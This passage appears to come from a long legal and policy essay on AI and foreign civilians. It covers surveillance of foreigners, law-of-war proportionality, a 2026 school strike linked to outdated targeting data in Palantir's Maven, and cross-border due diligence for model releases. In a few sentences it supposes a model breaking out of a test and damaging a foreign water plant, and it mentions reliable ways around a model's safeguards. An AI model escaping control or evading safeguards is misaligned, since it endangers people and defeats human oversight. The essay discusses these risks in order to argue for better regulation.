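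The UN committee that monitors the Covenant applies it to anyone within a state's "power or effective control", even abroad. In 2014 it told the United States that its surveillance must respect privacy regardless of the person's nationality or location. But "effective control" fits soldiers who hold a prisoner better than an agency that copies an email, because the agency controls the email but not its writer. If only physical control counts, though, a state may do things remotely that it would be barred from doing in person.

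European courts have extended surveillance protections to foreigners on two grounds. Germany's constitutional court ruled in 2020 that the constitution's protection of private communications binds the country's foreign intelligence service when it spies on foreigners abroad. In 2023 the European Court of Human Rights considered complaints against Britain from two men who lived in Florida and Berlin. It reasoned that if British agencies intercept and search messages in Britain, the interference happens in Britain, wherever the sender lives. The same reasoning would cover a Kenyan's messages on a server in California.

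Neither ruling binds the United States. Irion argues that the country has accepted no binding and enforceable treaty limiting mass surveillance with AI. The Covenant is binding, but the United States declared when ratifying it that people could not rely on it directly in American courts, so Irion is right about enforcement. But the German ruling shows that a country can give foreigners this right and still run an intelligence service.

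### A government's power over its own citizens

People who defend stricter limits at home usually point out that a government has far more power over its own citizens than over most people abroad, whom it cannot arrest, tax or prosecute. It can also stay in office by spying on opposition candidates, journalists and judges, which deprives voters of their means of correcting other abuses.

This is a strong case for domestic limits, and foreigners benefit from them too, since an American government that nobody could vote out would be dangerous everywhere. Most people's lives do depend much more on their own government than on the American one.

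Foreigners cannot vote in US elections, and the United States can use force against them that it hardly ever uses against its own citizens, such as drone strikes or invasion. Michael Hayden, a former director of both the NSA and the CIA, said in 2014, "We kill people based on metadata", which is the record of who contacted whom and when. He added that the agencies did not do this with the records of Americans' calls.

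A government can also pass what it knows about a person to someone who does have power over them. During the Indonesian massacres of 1965–66, an official at the American embassy in Jakarta gave the army lists of communists that reportedly contained thousands of names. He later said he had taken the names from the communist press. A model could compile such a list from public posts in hours, which is the danger Amodei described for Americans.

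Surveillance can also entrench a party in power abroad. A government that could read every politician's messages in a small foreign country could blackmail its opponents there and help keep a friendly party in office. Voters in that country would lose control of their government to a foreign one they could never vote for.

Part of this disagreement is about how likely the harm is, and an assessor can account for that without excluding anyone. Suppose a programme analyses 300 million residents and a billion foreigners, and seriously harms one in 1,000 residents but only one in 10,000 foreigners. It would harm 300,000 residents and 100,000 foreigners. On these invented figures, residents deserve most of the protection, but the harm to foreigners is still substantial. The counting model already lowers the expected harm to foreigners because a government has less power abroad, so an assessor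 who also puts them out of scope discounts them twice.

### What a contract can add to the law

A company might argue that a contract can only restate limits that the law already supports. The official memo that justified Anthropic's blacklisting partly supports this. In it, officials complained of terms "that would constrain the DoW beyond what is in the law", and those terms protected Americans. A supplier that demanded the same protections for Kenyans would presumably have fared no better.

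That is a plausible description of bargaining power, but a seller can refuse lawful uses of its product. Anthropic did so when it objected to surveillance that it accepted might be legal. Microsoft applied a broader rule in September 2025, when it cut off some services to an Israeli military unit after press reports that the unit was using its Azure cloud service to store and analyse millions of Palestinians' phone calls. Microsoft's president, Brad Smith, said the company did not provide technology for mass surveillance of civilians in any country, so its rule does not depend on nationality.

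OpenAI could also have cited existing law that gives foreigners some protection. Its original clause on intelligence cites the Fourth Amendment, the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and Executive Order 12333, but not Executive Order 14086. The department must obey that order while it is in force, so citing it would have added no new obligations.

If the contract had named the order, foreigners might have kept its protection even after a president revoked it, because OpenAI says the contract holds the department to today's surveillance laws and policies even if they change. The wording leaves room for doubt, since it specifies the 25 January 2023 version of the directive on autonomous weapons but gives no dated version of the surveillance rules.

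Enforcement is a separate weakness. Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude and had no technical means to enforce its policy. OpenAI kept its model in the cloud, with its own filters and security-cleared staff, so it has a better chance of noticing a breach, but it promised to check only for domestic surveillance.

Irion expects contractual safeguards to fail and argues that other governments should not seek similar terms from AI companies, because such terms would repeat the American division between citizens and everyone else. Irion wants binding multilateral rules that make states respect the privacy of digital communications when they use AI, with a national security exception that covers only national defence and excludes wars of aggression. In its talks with the United States, the European Union should insist that its citizens' data get safeguards equal to those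 for Americans' data.

Europeans won protections under Executive Order 14086 because American companies needed their data, but Kenya lacks the leverage to win reciprocal terms. A treaty could cover Kenyans too, but the states with the strongest intelligence agencies have the least reason to join, and outsiders could rarely check whether they complied. Irion's narrower exception would probably be hard to negotiate, since even the Council of Europe's AI treaty lets states exempt national security.

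### Chosen targets and whole populations

"Foreign intelligence" covers two different activities. In targeted surveillance, an agency has a reason to watch a particular person, such as an officer who commands missiles. In bulk analysis, the agency starts with everybody's data and looks for people worth watching. Anthropic supports "lawful" foreign intelligence without distinguishing between the two.

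AI changes bulk analysis more than bulk collection, because agencies have long been able to collect more than their staff could read. Suppose ten million people in one country each send 50 messages a day, averaging 20 words. If an analyst can read 1,000 messages a day, reading them all would take 500,000 analysts. A model that costs $1 per million words could read them for $10,000 a day.

The model would also wrongly flag people nobody had reason to suspect. If 1,000 of the ten million belong to an armed group, and the model finds 90% of them but wrongly flags one in 1,000 of everyone else, it would flag 900 members and about 10,000 other people. Roughly 92% of the people flagged would not belong to the group.

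A government's need to detect attacks can justify much targeted surveillance, even of foreigners who have done nothing wrong. It justifies bulk analysis only when the agency cannot find the danger by narrower means, which is close to Executive Order 14086's test for bulk collection. A right to privacy that applied across borders would not necessarily ban bulk methods, since the European Court of Human Rights permits bulk interception with safeguards at every stage.

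The argument about power over citizens supports tighter rules at home for both activities, but it does little to justify unlimited bulk analysis abroad, where nearly everyone whose messages the model processes is harmless. Foreigners' lack of a vote is a strong reason not to sort a whole population, though a weak reason to leave a hostile missile commander alone. Amodei's point about scattered details applies to bulk analysis anywhere, because a Kenyan's movements and friendships reveal as much as an Ohioan's.

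Bulk analysis abroad also catches Americans who write to people there. Tech Policy Press' *Five Unresolved Issues in OpenAI's Deal with the Department of Defense* raises the question of how a ban on "intentional" surveillance applies when Americans turn up incidentally in a large dataset. If 1% of those 500 million daily messages were to or from an American, the model would read five million of them a day without anyone intending it. A ban on analysing whole civilian populations would protect those Americans and the foreigners they write to without anyone having to work out each sender's nationality first, and the department could still watch the missile commander.

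## Foreign civilians in the law of war

An intelligence agency that tracks a hostile missile commander might pass the commander's location to an air force. In wartime, the air force may lawfully kill the commander, sometimes even if it expects civilians nearby to die. The law of war permits deaths that no peacetime regulator would accept, but it gives a foreign civilian the same weight as one of the attacker's own citizens.

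### The main rules and whom they bind

Most of these rules appear in Additional Protocol I, a 1977 treaty that supplements the Geneva Conventions. Article 48 contains the rule of distinction, which says armed forces must tell civilians apart from combatants, and civilian buildings from military ones, and may direct operations only against military targets. Article 51 bans attacks on civilians and indiscriminate attacks, such as those that don't aim at a specific military target. It also contains the rule of proportionality, which forbids an attack if the expected civilian harm would be "excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage anticipated".

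Article 57 requires planners to do "everything feasible" to verify that a target is military, choose weapons and tactics that reduce civilian harm, and warn people where circumstances permit. They must call off an attack if it becomes clear that the target is civilian or that the harm would be excessive. If they are unsure whether a school has a military use, Article 52 requires them to presume that it doesn't.

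Under Article 36, a state that develops or acquires a new weapon, means or method of warfare must determine whether international law would forbid its use. Lawyers disagree about whether this covers software that only recommends targets, which injures nobody by itself but influences whom an army attacks. Even if it does, a review might miss dangers such as an outdated database entry for a particular street, because it examines a system's design and normal use.

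More than 170 states have joined the treaty, including Russia, China and Britain. The United States and Iran signed but never ratified it, and Israel never signed, so it bound none of the three countries that went to war in February 2026. Customary law binds them instead. It arises from what states consistently do in the belief that the law requires it. The United States accepts distinction and proportionality as custom, and Israel's Supreme Court applied both in a 2006 judgment on targeted killing. The duty to take precautions is also customary, though states disagree about some details. The duty to review new weapons is the least clearly customary, but the United States has done so since the 1970s under its own policy.

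### How proportionality differs from cost-benefit analysis

In the counting model, an assessor can weigh any benefit against the harm, including profits and jobs, but a commander can weigh only a concrete and direct military advantage. The Red Cross's 1987 commentary on the treaty excludes advantages that are hardly perceptible or would appear only in the long term. If bombing a port would delay an enemy brigade by two days, raise the price of the attacker's oil exports and help its president win an election, the commander could count only the delay.

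Expected harm to any civilian is weighed against the military advantage of an attack. Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions defines civilians as people who are not members of the armed forces, without mentioning nationality. Article 49 applies the same rules when a state attacks its own enemy-occupied territory, so its citizens there have the same protection as foreigners abroad.

The test is whether the expected civilian harm is "excessive" compared with the military advantage, which leaves commanders much more freedom than a requirement to show a net benefit would. There is no agreed way to weigh civilian lives against the military value of destroying a bridge. But no advantage can justify deliberately attacking civilians, even if the attack would end the war early and save more people than it killed.

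The proportionality rule also applies to each attack separately. If an air force expects each of 13,000 strikes to kill one civilian, and no single death is excessive, the rule sets no limit on the total. An assessment of a whole AI system would at least have to add up the deaths.

### One strike and three groups of neighbours

Suppose an air force wants to bomb a warehouse in a foreign city where the enemy keeps 40 rockets. Its planners would work through these steps:

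1. They verify that the warehouse still holds rockets. If their evidence is four years old, they look for something newer.
2. They estimate who else is there. Twelve people live next door, and nine of them usually go out during the day.
3. They look for a less harmful method. Bombing at noon instead of midnight cuts the expected deaths from twelve to three, and a smaller bomb cuts them to two.
4. The commander compares two deaths with the loss of 40 rockets that the enemy is likely to fire that week, and decides that the deaths would not be excessive.
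5. They warn the neighbours, unless a warning would let the enemy move the rockets, and call off the strike if a crowd gathers outside.

If the neighbours were aid workers from the attacker's own country, or from a neutral one, the expected deaths and the military advantage would be the same, so the decision should be the same. If the deaths of two fellow citizens would be excessive, so would the deaths of two local people. The test excludes political consequences, such as outrage at home over the killing of fellow citizens, even though these might make a commander want to cancel the attack.

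Nationality can still help planners estimate harm, though it doesn't change how much each death should count. If the aid agency has told the air force that its staff leave the building at noon, the planners can expect fewer deaths among the staff.

A government can partly avoid equal treatment because the law never requires it to attack. It could bomb when only foreigners are at risk, hold back when its own citizens are, and defend each decision as lawful. Outsiders could detect this only by comparing how commanders judged similar cases, and armed forces rarely publish records of those judgments.

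### Soldiers' safety and foreign civilians

Suppose ground troops could destroy the rockets without killing any neighbours, but the planners expect to lose one soldier. The treaty doesn't specify how much risk soldiers must accept to spare civilians. When Australia and New Zealand joined, they declared that military advantage includes the security of the attacking forces.

Asa Kasher, a philosopher who helped write the Israeli army's code of ethics, and Amos Yadlin, an Israeli general, ranked the state's duties in *Military Ethics of Fighting Terror* (2005). The state should first protect its own civilians, then foreign civilians under its effective control, then its own soldiers, and then foreign civilians outside its control. On this ranking, the air force may bomb the warehouse to avoid losing the soldier. Kasher and Yadlin argue that the state needs a compelling reason to endanger a soldier,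 who is a citizen in uniform and often a conscript. They also argue that a state is not responsible for the fact that militants live among other people in a place it doesn't control.

Avishai Margalit and Michael Walzer replied in *Israel: Civilians and Combatants* (2009). They imagine that the Lebanese armed group Hezbollah has seized a kibbutz in northern Israel, and vary who the civilians there are, from Israelis to foreign volunteers to villagers from southern Lebanon. In every version, they argue, Israel should fight "with the same care as if your citizens were the noncombatants". They say soldiers should accept some risk to avoid killing civilians, because soldiers have weapons and training and can injure others, while civilians can't.

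Margalit and Walzer have the better argument about bystanders. An army's control of an area affects what it can do for people there, such as evacuating them, but the army controls its own bombing either way. Their example is less clear when the civilians are Israeli hostages, because the army would then also be rescuing its own citizens. A state may take greater risks to rescue its own people, just as it may favour them when it gives aid, but that doesn't allow it to take less care to avoid killing others.

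Their rule also leaves open how much risk soldiers must take, and a state could satisfy it by taking little care of anybody. The dispute matters less when the attacker's soldiers aren't in danger. A missile has no crew, so checking a newer satellite image before launching it doesn't put anyone at risk, though the attacker might lose the advantage of surprise if the delay is long.

### Where AI enters

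AI can affect every step of the warehouse decision. The American military uses Palantir's Maven Smart System to combine radar signals, satellite and drone images, intercepted communications and other sources into one picture of the battlefield. The system also identifies which unit is best placed to strike a target and suggests weapons and routes, according to the Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran*.

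Software can suggest people as targets, as well as places. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine* reported that an Israeli system called Lavender had marked as many as 37,000 Palestinians as suspected militants, and that officers knew about 10% of its markings were wrong. At that rate, about 3,700 of the 37,000 would have been marked by mistake. The magazine's sources said that some officers spent about 20 seconds on each name and that the army accepted 15 or 20 civilian deaths to kill one junior militant. The Israeli army denied using AI to identify militants and described the system as a database for cross-checking intelligence.

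Casualty estimates depend heavily on what the attacker thinks a building is. If a database lists a school as a barracks, the software may estimate that no civilians are inside, and any military advantage will then outweigh the expected harm. In the counting model, the law sets the weight w at 1, but the mistaken entry reduces q to zero.

Reviewers who work faster have less time to find civilian sites listed as targets because of out-of-date records. If 1% of 13,000 targets were such sites, reviewers who caught 90% of them would leave 13 on the list, while rushed reviewers who caught half would leave 65.

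Records about foreign places are also harder to correct. Everyone in a town may know that a building is a school, but they have no access to a foreign army's database and may not know that it lists their town.

### The Minab school strike

On 28 February 2026, the United States and Israel attacked Iran. *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* (O'Connor, 2026) reports that they struck more than 1,000 targets in 24 hours with help from Maven, and 13,000 within a month. On the first day, missiles hit the Shajareh Tayyebeh primary school in Minab, southern Iran.

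The strike in Minab killed more than 150 people, most of them children, but nobody has published a final count. Gulf News' *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* reports that a UN fact-finding mission counted at least 178 deaths in two strikes. Of these, 22 were at a sports complex in Lamerd, which implies at least 156 in Minab. Iranian state media reported 168.

The school shared a walled compound with a naval base of the Revolutionary Guard, a branch of Iran's armed forces, and had once been part of the base, according to an Associated Press analysis in The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026). It belonged to a group of schools for families with close ties to the Guard and other state institutions. This did not change the children's legal protection, because the children of soldiers are civilians.

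Signs that the building had become a school had been visible for years. The first entry below comes from The New York Times (2026), and the next two come from a Washington Post analysis that The Philadelphia Inquirer carried. The last two come from a Bloomberg investigation summarised in *Pentagon Blames AI for Strike on Iranian School That Killed 123 Children* (Erfan, 2026).

| Date | What changed or became visible |
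|---|---|
| 2013–2016 | A fence separated the building from the base |
| 2015–2016 | Separate entrances appeared |
| 2017 | Google Earth showed an outdoor play area |
| 2018 | A satellite image showed painted walls, a football pitch and playground markings |
| 2019 | An American analyst noticed the changes but recorded them in a system with no link to the main database |

The evidence that an American missile hit the school because of old data is strong. A preliminary military inquiry reached that conclusion in March, and several news organisations later confirmed parts of it with officials. But the Trump administration has not directly accepted responsibility. Members of Congress asked for the Pentagon's findings in July (Stewart and Ali, 2026, *Lawmakers demand Pentagon release findings from probe of Iran school strike*), and the Pentagon had not published them by 26 November.

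Whether the strike was a crime is disputed. In September the UN mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe that the United States had committed the war crime of launching an indiscriminate attack. It concluded that the school building was the intended point of impact and was not hit accidentally by a missile meant for the base. It found no sign that the building had a military use. It considered the United States reckless and called the failure to identify the school "beyond mere negligence" (Anzalone 2026, *UN Report*). The White House and the State Department rejected the report.

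The mission's standard of proof is lower than a criminal court's, and lawyers disagree about whether recklessness is enough for every war crime. The intended target is also in some doubt. Ynetnews' *UN says US strikes in Iran were war crimes* (2026), a Reuters story, reports that the mission found the United States had intelligence placing a senior commander at the site, while most other accounts mention only the naval base. The duty to verify doesn't depend on criminal intent. If the reports about old data are right, the United States probably broke that duty, because a recent photograph would have shown a playground. Human Rights Watch's *Iran* (2026) also treats the outdated intelligence as a failure to take all feasible precautions.

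### Whether AI was to blame

Bloomberg reported that Pentagon investigators listed overreliance on AI among the causes. Maven had cut the time needed to build and check target lists from hours to minutes, and some staff at Central Command, which ran the American campaign, expected it to detect that the Minab intelligence was out of date, but it did not. Palantir replied that it "is not responsible for the underlying data nor identifying intelligence deficiencies", and that there was no evidence its software was at fault.

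Other accounts blame people. Semafor's *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* reports that human reviewers would normally have checked the targets in the 24 to 48 hours before the strike, but would have had little reason to doubt the record unless they compared new satellite photographs with old ones. According to The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026), CNN's sources said that the Pentagon's target-development platform contained warnings to re-check old intelligence, and that officials ignored them for "expediency". The legal scholar Rebecca Crootof takes a similar view in *Blame the Pentagon, Not AI, for Preventable Targeting Mistakes* (2026).

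These accounts conflict less than they seem to. AI did not create the false record, which had survived years of human analysis. But software that speeds up targeting gives people less time to find a false record, and they are more likely to miss one if they assume the software is checking the records. The warnings CNN described may have been in a different system from the one Central Command's staff relied on. Until the Pentagon publishes its report, outsiders can't tell whether a slower review would have saved the school.

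After the strike, Palantir gave Maven new features that re-examine intelligence and flag inconsistencies that human reviewers missed. This suggests that such a check was technically feasible, though it doesn't prove that the company was at fault. Air Force Times cites 2024 Pentagon data in which Maven identified objects correctly about 60% of the time, compared with 84% for human analysts. Those figures are old, and they measure object recognition, which is a different problem from trusting an outdated label.

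Claude's role in the strike is unknown. Maven ran Claude at the time, according to The Next Web, which wrote in June that Anthropic's Dario Amodei did not know what role, if any, the model had. Amodei also said that a human makes the final decision. His uncertainty is plausible, because Anthropic could not see what the department typed into Claude. That lack of access also means the company can't learn from the most lethal mistakes its model might contribute to. A US government brief says that the Pentagon uses xAI's Grok in Project Maven for operations against Iran, according to Outlook India's *US Military Deployed Elon Musk's Grok AI For Iran Airstrikes*, but that is not evidence that Grok was involved in the Minab strike.

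### The Pentagon's civilian harm programme

The United States had recently built an organisation to prevent this kind of mistake. In August 2021, an American strike in Afghanistan killed ten civilians, seven of them children, after the military misidentified its target. The following year, Defense Secretary Lloyd Austin approved a plan that placed civilian harm specialists in military commands, set up a centre to study past mistakes, and required planners to challenge their own assumptions about targets.

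Austin's successor, Pete Hegseth, dismantled most of it. According to Bloomberg, the Pentagon cut its civilian harm staff by roughly 90%, to fewer than 20 people, and Central Command's team shrank from ten to one. No civilian harm official reviewed the Minab site before the strike.

If comparing a target's record with a public map and a recent photograph takes half an hour, checking 1,000 targets would take 500 hours. That is a little over a week's work for ten people, or more than twelve weeks for one. The old team could therefore have checked the opening day's list if it had received the list early enough. It is unknown whether the team would have done so or whether commanders would have listened.

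Hegseth has argued that restrictive rules make American forces less effective. The cuts did not change the law, and commanders and their lawyers still have to verify targets. But Larry Lewis, a former Pentagon adviser on civilian harm, told O'Connor that civilian casualties often came from false assumptions that nobody challenged, and that AI can speed up such errors. He also said militaries rarely ask for features that protect civilians, and so don't get them.

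About three weeks after the strike, Bloomberg Government's *Pentagon to Push AI Battlefield Integration With Focus on Maven* (2026) reported that the Pentagon had decided to give Maven stable long-term funding. Hudson (2026), in *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule*, objects that no rule requires a pause, an independent audit and a public account after grave civilian harm. Pausing every use of Maven during a war could also endanger soldiers and civilians. A narrower rule could suspend strikes on targets with old records until someone rechecked the records.

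### Which principles suit peacetime AI

The ban on discounting foreigners seems to transfer to peacetime. If an air force must give full weight to civilians in a country it is fighting, a developer can hardly give less to people in a country at peace with its own. The ban applies even where there is no threat of retaliation. Under Article 51, a state must respect civilians even when its enemy does not, and the rule protects people in countries that have no air force. By the same reasoning, Kenyans would be protected even if Kenya had no dangerous AI model to withhold in return.

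Kasher and Yadlin's ranking doesn't help a developer much either. They put soldiers' lives ahead of those of some foreign civilians, but a developer that skips a safety test is usually protecting its revenue or release date rather than anyone's life.

The duty to verify also carries over to AI development, and should be stricter in peacetime, because a developer usually has more time than a commander under attack. The presumption about schools has a useful equivalent for developers, who should assume that a filter doesn't work in Kiswahili if they don't know whether it does. This rule would block every release if it applied to every language, so it would have to cover only those in which the model is fluent enough to do harm.

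The restriction on benefits applies only partly to AI risk assessments. Anthropic has justified its risks by listing the benefits of the company's work as a whole. Under a "concrete and direct" standard, it would have to show what a particular release was likely to achieve. But peacetime benefits come in many kinds, and an assessor who ignored a model's help in treating disease would also be leaving out people whom the release affects.

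The law of war accepts some incidental civilian deaths because states at war will keep fighting, and few would obey a rule that banned every attack likely to kill a civilian. That acceptance does not carry over to AI risk assessments, because a developer can delay a release, restrict it or add a safeguard. Peacetime law is also much stricter about killing. Police, for example, may not blow up an illegal arms store if they expect to kill two neighbours, unless they have no other way to save lives.

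Peacetime regulators accept some deaths, for example from cars and medicines, but the people at risk usually share the benefits, and regulators can demand safer designs. Letting outsiders die so that one side can gain on a rival is different. Technological competition is not an armed conflict, and even in a war a larger share of the AI market would not count as a military advantage. Officials who describe AI as a race with China may still be tempted to think like commanders and accept deaths abroad for the sake of winning.

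## Duties to prevent cross-border harm, and remedies for victims

In peacetime, states also have a duty under the no-harm rule to take care that activities under their control do not cause significant harm in other states. The rule comes from disputes about pollution, so it fits the river factory in the earlier examples better than an AI model. But unlike most AI laws, it can require a state to warn the countries at risk.

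### From smelter fumes to greenhouse gases

In the 1920s and 1930s, fumes from a smelter at Trail, in British Columbia, drifted across the border and damaged crops and trees in the American state of Washington. A private company owned the smelter, but an arbitration tribunal held Canada responsible. In 1941 it ruled that no state may permit a use of its territory that causes serious injury by fumes in another state, if the evidence of injury is clear and convincing. Canada had to prevent the smelter from causing further damage in Washington, according to the International Law Commission's *Draft articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities, with commentaries* (2001).

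Two pulp mills on the river between Uruguay and Argentina led to a more detailed ruling. Under a 1975 treaty, Uruguay had to inform a joint river commission before authorising the mills. It issued the first environmental permits without doing so, and sent Argentina the impact assessments only afterwards. In *Pulp Mills on the River Uruguay (Argentina v. Uruguay)* (2010), the International Court of Justice found, by 13 votes to one, that Uruguay had broken its duties to inform, notify and negotiate. It also found, by 11 votes to three, that Uruguay had not broken its duty to prevent pollution, because there was no conclusive evidence that the one mill in operation had harmed the river or that Uruguay had been careless.

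In a passage that the Climate Litigation Database quotes, the judges also said that general international law, apart from the treaty, may now require an impact assessment whenever a proposed industrial activity risks significant harm across a border. But each state decides what its assessment contains. Nothing Argentina cited gave people living near the river a right to be consulted, although Uruguay had consulted them.

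Argentina won on procedure, but the judges treated their finding in its favour as a sufficient remedy and refused to order Uruguay to dismantle the mill or pay compensation. If courts took the same approach to AI, a government that failed to warn Kenya about a dangerous model could lose the case while the model stayed on sale.

Fumes from one smelter are easier to trace than greenhouse gases, which every country emits. In July 2025 the International Court of Justice considered climate change in an advisory opinion, which does not bind states but sets out the court's view of existing law. The court held that states must still prevent significant harm despite the "diffuse and multifaceted nature" of the conduct behind climate change (quoted in Clifford Chance's *ICJ clarifies the legal duty of States to safeguard the climate*, 2025). According to Gilbert + Tobin's *A landmark climate verdict*,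 states owe this duty to the international community as a whole.

The duty is one of due diligence. A state must use all the means at its disposal to prevent the harm, but it has not broken the duty if it does so and the harm still happens. The legal blog Völkerrechtsblog explains that a state must take more care when the harm is more probable or more serious. For climate change, the standard is "stringent", according to the University of Auckland. In the full opinion, which the United Nations published, the judges expected more of states with more money and expertise, and said that a state fails in its duty if it disregards plausible signs of a risk. By similar reasoning, the United States and China would have to do the most to prevent harm from AI, since they have most of the frontier developers.

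The judges were more flexible about procedure. A state can assess ordinary sources of greenhouse gases through general procedures, but it should assess particularly significant projects individually, including their possible downstream effects. Due diligence "sometimes" requires a state to notify and consult other states. The state must do so when a planned activity creates a risk of significant harm and the states need to talk to work out how to prevent it. A government could treat AI similarly, with one general procedure for ordinary chatbots and an individual assessment for each frontier model.

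### A model release under the 2001 articles

The International Law Commission, a UN body of legal experts, tried to set out the whole duty in its 2001 articles. The UN General Assembly took note of them, as their main drafter recalls in *Articles on Prevention of Transboundary Harm from Hazardous Activities* (Pemmaraju, 2023). *Prevention of transboundary damage from hazardous activities* (International Law Commission, 2015) lists no treaty based on them. The articles therefore bind states only where they match customary law, though the judges in the climate case cited the commentary on them.

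Suppose an American developer wants to release a model that can find flaws in hospital and payment systems, and Kenya's systems are badly exposed. If the articles applied, they would give Kenya much more protection than California's SB 53 does. They set no minimum number of victims. Harm is "significant" if it is more than detectable, even if it is not serious, and Article 2 covers both a high probability of significant harm and a low probability of disaster.

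Article 6 would require the US government's prior authorisation for the release. Neither California nor New York requires developers to get such permission. Article 7 would require the government to base its decision on an assessment of possible harm abroad. The developer could write the assessment, but the government would have to designate an authority to evaluate it, and accept responsibility for that authority's conclusions.

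If the assessment found a risk of significant harm, Article 8 would require the United States to send Kenya the assessment and the technical information behind it, then wait up to six months for a reply. Article 14 would let the United States withhold security and industrial secrets, such as instructions for exploiting a flaw, but it would still have to share as much as it could about the danger's type and extent. Article 13 would require both governments to inform the public at risk and ask for its views, which is more than the people living beside the River Uruguay could demand.

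Kenya could ask for consultations but could not veto the release. If talks failed, the United States could go ahead, as long as it took Kenya's interests into account. If the United States had told Kenya nothing, Article 11 would let Kenya demand a documented explanation and, during the talks, a pause for a reasonable period where appropriate. To make that demand, Kenya would need reasonable grounds for believing it was in danger, which are hard to establish without access to the model.

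In June 2026 Anthropic expected rivals to match Mythos Preview within 6 to 12 months, so a full six-month wait could use up half or all of its lead. The developer's government might also have to notify nearly every country. It would be more practical to send them all a single assessment and give them 30 days to reply, which is as long as the US government wanted for its own agencies to test new models.

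Article 10 lists what the two governments should weigh in their talks:

| Factor in Article 10 | What the two governments would compare |
|---|---|
| Degree of risk, and means of preventing or repairing the harm | How likely attacks are, and whether Kenyan hospitals could repair their systems in time |
| Importance of the activity to the state of origin, relative to the harm elsewhere | American gains from the model and Kenyan losses |
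| Risk to the environment | Pollution, if an attacker could damage an industrial plant |
| Willingness to share the cost of prevention | Whether Kenya would pay for protection beyond what the United States owes it |
| Economic viability and alternatives | Whether a staged release would still be profitable |
| Standards in the affected state and elsewhere | Kenya's rules for similar systems, or international ones |

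The commission gave these factors no fixed weights. If the model earned Americans $10 billion and cost Kenyans $300 million, a comparison in dollars would favour release by more than 30 to one, even if the losses ruined thousands of families. Equity weights would reduce that ratio, but Article 10 does not require them. The second factor mentions advantages only to the state of origin, so the governments would have to add the model's benefits to Kenya themselves, which they may do because the list of factors is open.

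The article also accepts that a state may sometimes leave its neighbour with a risk because the activity causing it is valuable at home. As under the Kaldor-Hicks test, nobody would have to compensate the Kenyans left worse off.

Article 15 bars a state from discriminating between victims by nationality, residence or where the injury might occur when it gives them access to its courts. A Kenyan patient should therefore be able to use an American court on the same terms as a patient in Ohio, and the court could not turn the Kenyan away merely because the harm happened in Nairobi. But the article guarantees only equal access, so if American law gives the Ohio patient no claim, the Kenyan patient has none either.

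### Where AI strains the rule

The greatest obstacle to applying the articles to AI is that Article 1 limits them to harm caused through an activity's "physical consequences". The commission added this limit to exclude the effects of monetary and social policy. Its commentary gives the example of a weapons stockpile. The articles do not cover harm from someone firing the weapons, because storing them does not in itself lead to their use. They could cover harm from an accidental explosion, because that danger comes from the explosives themselves.

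A criminal who uses a model to attack a hospital resembles the person who fires the weapon. A model that breaks out of a test and damages a foreign water plant is more like the explosion, but the commission also wanted the activity itself to have a physical quality, and a government could argue that software has none. The pictures of Julie Yukari fall well outside the articles because they wronged her without physical effect. The articles easily cover fumes from a power station that supplies a data centre near a border.

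Older cases give a broader basis for the duty. In 1949 the International Court of Justice ruled on the deaths of British sailors whose ships had struck mines in Albanian waters. It held Albania responsible because Albania must have known about the mines and gave no warning, though the court did not find that Albania had laid them. The judges said a state must not knowingly let others use its territory "for acts contrary to the rights of other States". That wording is not limited to physical harm, and it covers misuse by third parties.

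The *Alabama* arbitration of 1872 is an even closer parallel. A British shipyard had built the *Alabama* for the Confederacy, which used it to attack the Union's merchant ships during the American Civil War. The tribunal made Britain pay because it had not done enough to stop the ship from leaving. Britain argued that due diligence meant "such care as Governments ordinarily employ in their domestic concerns". The tribunal objected that a neutral country must change inadequate laws. By that standard, a government with weak AI rules could not excuse itself by saying that it protects its own residents no better than foreigners.

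Neither case settles the question for AI. The *Alabama* tribunal applied the duties of a neutral country in wartime, and Britain had received warnings about one particular ship. A government whose companies serve hundreds of millions of users knows that some users will commit crimes, but usually not who or where. Its defence is weaker once it learns of a specific danger, such as a reliable way around a model's safeguards.

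Diffuse causes are less of a barrier to claims than they were before the climate opinion, but responsibility for AI harm is harder to divide among countries than responsibility for emissions. An attacker might combine models from two countries with publicly available code, and nobody has figures for each country's share of the harm from AI. For carbon dioxide, the judges could cite an estimate that developed countries produced 57% of emissions from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019. The judges were also writing about environmental harm, so a government could deny that their reasoning extends to fraud or fake pictures.

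A government that fails to look for danger is still bound by the articles. The commission defined risk by what a properly informed observer knew or ought to have known, and it expected states to keep looking for activities that carry such risks. Ignorance would therefore have been a poor defence for a government that heard the early warnings about Facebook in Myanmar, if the articles had covered that kind of harm.

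### A duty to regulate AI under human rights law

Human rights law protects individuals directly and does not require harm to have a physical cause. In *Confronting Catastrophic Risk*, Druzin, Boute and Ramsden (2025) use this law to argue that states already have a legal duty to regulate AI because it might cause human extinction. They start from expert opinion that the risk is uncertain but above zero. In a 2022 survey they cite, more than a third of AI researchers thought AI could cause a catastrophe this century as bad as an all-out nuclear war.

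They then apply the precautionary principle, under which a state should not put off preventing serious or irreversible harm merely because the science is uncertain. They consider it a general principle of international law that now covers every existential risk. Finally, they cite the right to life, which obliges states not only to refrain from killing people but also to protect them from threats to their lives.

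The second step is the most open to dispute. Druzin and colleagues acknowledge that lawyers still disagree about what the precautionary principle requires. The climate opinion gives their argument some support, since the judges treated precaution as part of due diligence. But the judges used it to decide how much care a state must take in preventing environmental harm. The claim that precaution creates a duty to regulate a different kind of danger goes further than that.

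Precaution can support either delaying AI or proceeding with it, since patients whom AI might have helped to save could die during a delay. Extinction is a special case, and there is good reason to give it great weight, because nobody would be left to correct the mistake. But a government cannot determine from this alone how long a delay is worthwhile.

Even a government that accepted a duty to prevent cross-border harm would not know what it had to do. Druzin and colleagues objected that existing rules did not address extinction. California has since passed SB 53, which covers a model's escape from control. Lawyers could disagree about whether this fulfils the duty or whether only a power to block training would be enough.

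Whether the duty extends to people abroad is disputed. The United States reads the main human rights treaty as protecting only people in its territory, and applies that reading when it spies on foreigners. In 2018 the UN committee that monitors the treaty said that the right to life also covers people abroad if a state's activities affect their lives directly and foreseeably, but the committee's view does not bind states. The dispute matters when a model mainly endangers people in another country, such as Kenya, but hardly matters for extinction, which would kill a state's own residents too.

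### The UN panel and dialogue

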